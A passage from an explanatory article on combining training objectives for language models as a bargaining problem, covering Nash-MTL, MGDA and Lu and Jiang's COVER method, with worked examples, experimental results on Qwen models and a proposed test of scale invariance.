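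Because the model writes out its payoffs, a company can edit them after training. In one example, Zhu and colleagues subtract the cost of tokens from the user's payoffs, to represent a customer who pays by the token. The model then answers directly instead of asking for clarification. They acknowledge that a provider could use the same technique to favour its own profits, but argue that a visible payoff table would at least make this easier to detect.

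### Bargaining over gradients

Nash-MTL, a 2022 method by Navon and colleagues, treats training objectives as the parties bargaining over each change to a network's parameters. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a small change would raise that objective's reward fastest. If gₘ is objective m's gradient and d is the change, the reward rises by about the dot product gₘ · d. Nash-MTL looks for the change of a given small length that maximises the product of these increases.

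By the same argument as for policies, the best step points in the same direction as

Σₘ gₘ / (gₘ · d),

where each gradient's weight is 1 divided by that objective's improvement.

Other training methods correspond to other rules. Adding the gradients maximises the sum of the improvements. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, and a step in that direction maximises the smallest improvement. Suppose a network has two parameters and two objectives, with gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows the best step of length 1 under each method.

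| Method | Step | Improvement in objective 1 | Improvement in objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0.995, 0.100) | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.707, 0.707) | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| MGDA | (0.100, 0.995) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the second objective's reward is multiplied by 10, all three methods take the step (0.707, 0.707), but only Nash-MTL took that same step before the change.

However, a series of Nash bargains over gradients need not lead to the Nash solution for utilities. If the feasible set is the one from the running example, party 1's utility equals the first parameter, and party 2's equals the second, then Nash-MTL raises both parameters equally from the reference response until no further step helps both parties. It stops at the equal-gains solution, (3.43, 3.43).

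Now suppose that a unit of the second parameter gives party 2 only 0.4 units of utility. The feasible utilities and the starting point stay the same, but the method stops at about (6.52, 2.61), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It would reach the Nash solution, C, only if each unit of the second parameter gave party 2 0.5 units. The outcome therefore depends on how the network's parameters affect the rewards, which is unrelated to what either party deserves.

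Because its default moves with the network, gradient bargaining also ignores how much each objective has already gained. It sets no fixed minimum for any objective. In theory, a small enough step makes no objective worse, but real steps have a finite size and rely on gradients estimated from a sample of responses, so a series of them can take an objective below its starting level.

### Nash-MTL on language models

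*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine existing ways of combining objectives. In the main experiment, small language models solved mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test set. Each response earned separate rewards for a correct answer, a clear step-by-step layout and brevity. Lu and Jiang used the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE++ for their main runs and repeated the mathematics experiment with GRPO.

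The paper defines interference as one objective falling well below its peak while another improves. Interference depended more on the model than on the method. On Qwen3-1.7B, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives, while simple addition with equal weights eventually lost 0.20 of its peak accuracy. On both versions of the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nash-MTL lost at least 0.10. The instruction-tuned version started with an accuracy of 0.48, and every method ended between 0.38 and 0.46, except one that hardly changed the model. Nash bargaining at every step therefore left accuracy below its starting level. Switching to GRPO did not change which models showed interference.

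Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its reward is no longer closely related to the signal that drives training. They prove that a small training step raises an objective if its reward has positive covariance with that signal and lowers it if the covariance is negative. Suppose a policy gives responses A and B from the running example half the time each, and is trained on the total reward. The total's covariance with party 1's reward is 15, because A scores higher than B on both, and its covariance with party 2's reward is −6. A small training step would therefore help party 1 and hurt party 2.

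With Nash weights, the step would not change either party's expected utility. The coin toss is worth (5, 2), so the weights are 1/5 and 1/2. A and B then both get a combined score of 2, so both covariances are zero. This fits the earlier result that the coin toss is the Nash solution when only A, B and R are available.

The covariance doesn't explain every decline. On the base version of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total was almost never negative on the training prompts. Lu and Jiang point out that their result describes a single step of training, which takes hundreds of steps.

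With the base version of Qwen2.5, COVER's accuracy fell only 0.04 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for equal weights, and finished at 0.42, at least as high as Nash-MTL's. These figures come from single runs. Over three runs with the accuracy target that Lu and Jiang list among their settings, COVER finished at 0.351 and equal weights at 0.358. COVER did clearly better, at 0.435, only when a much higher target raised accuracy's share of the total weight from a third to 74%. A developer who already knows that accuracy matters most could have given it more weight from the start.

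A second experiment scored the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 on three rewards: following instructions that a program can check, brevity, and "helpfulness", which Lu and Jiang measured by counting words up to 150. The table gives average final scores over three runs, including those for a method based on Tchebycheff scalarisation. This method favours the objective furthest below its best score so far, so it resembles the equal-loss rule.

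| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

Nash-MTL's average helpfulness was about 0.13 below its starting level, but results varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31. COVER and equal weights gave results similar to each other and were much more stable. The Tchebycheff method ended up producing single-token responses. MGDA ran without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so its result is not strictly comparable with the others.

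The brevity reward makes both experiments a poor test of bargaining because its standard changes during training, while a party to a bargain is supposed to keep the same preferences throughout. A response earns the reward if it is shorter than the average of all the training responses so far. As the model's responses get shorter, that average falls, so a response that once scored 1 may later score 0.

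Brevity also starts at its maximum of 1, because there is no average to beat before training. If we measure gains from the original model, no policy can improve brevity, so the product of gains can never be positive. Gradient bargaining is still possible because it applies only to the next step. The final scores are therefore evidence about Nash-MTL as a training method, but they provide little evidence about whether the Nash solution would be a good compromise.

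Lu and Jiang also trained the base version of Qwen2.5 on each mathematics objective alone, which is how a developer would estimate the ideal point for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Accuracy rose from 0.020 to 0.535 when it was the only objective. With equal weights on all three objectives it rose to 0.359, which is 66% of that gain. But clarity reached 0.948 on its own and 0.992 with the other two, above its supposed maximum. Training on one objective doesn't always find the best policy for it, so a developer should take each party's highest score from all the runs available.

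### Scale, defaults and the people affected

None of these experiments multiplied one party's entire reward by a constant and retrained the model, which would be an easy way to check scale invariance. Zhu and colleagues came closest, changing the weights inside the user's and the model's scores by 0.1. They conclude that their chosen weights lie in a stable region, since 58.2% of responses met their standard of efficiency with those weights and between 52.1% and 59.0% did with the others. But their tables list several sets of weights twice with different results, in one case 55.8% and 58.7%, so differences of two or three points may be chance. The weights in each score also add up to 1 throughout, so the test changes the balance within each party's score but not how much that score counts.

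Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Lu and Jiang compared models trained with gains counted from different defaults.

Of the researchers discussed in this section, only Bakker and colleagues asked the members of a disagreeing group to judge the compromise written for them. Zhu and colleagues had three raters who could represent users in general, but a formula represented the other party. Lu and Jiang used rewards that a program can calculate instead of learned preferences, because errors in a reward model would have made the training methods harder to compare.

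A direct test of the Nash solution would need two groups with conflicting wishes and a reward model for each. The developer would train one policy on the product of the groups' average gains over the reference policy and another on the sum, then multiply one group's rewards by 10 and repeat both runs. If training follows the theory, the policy trained on the product should stay the same, and the one trained on the sum should move towards what that group wants. Members of both groups could then compare the two policies with the reference policy, without knowing which was which. Their answers would show whether the gains predicted by the reward models were real, and whether the group that did worse under the sum noticed the difference.
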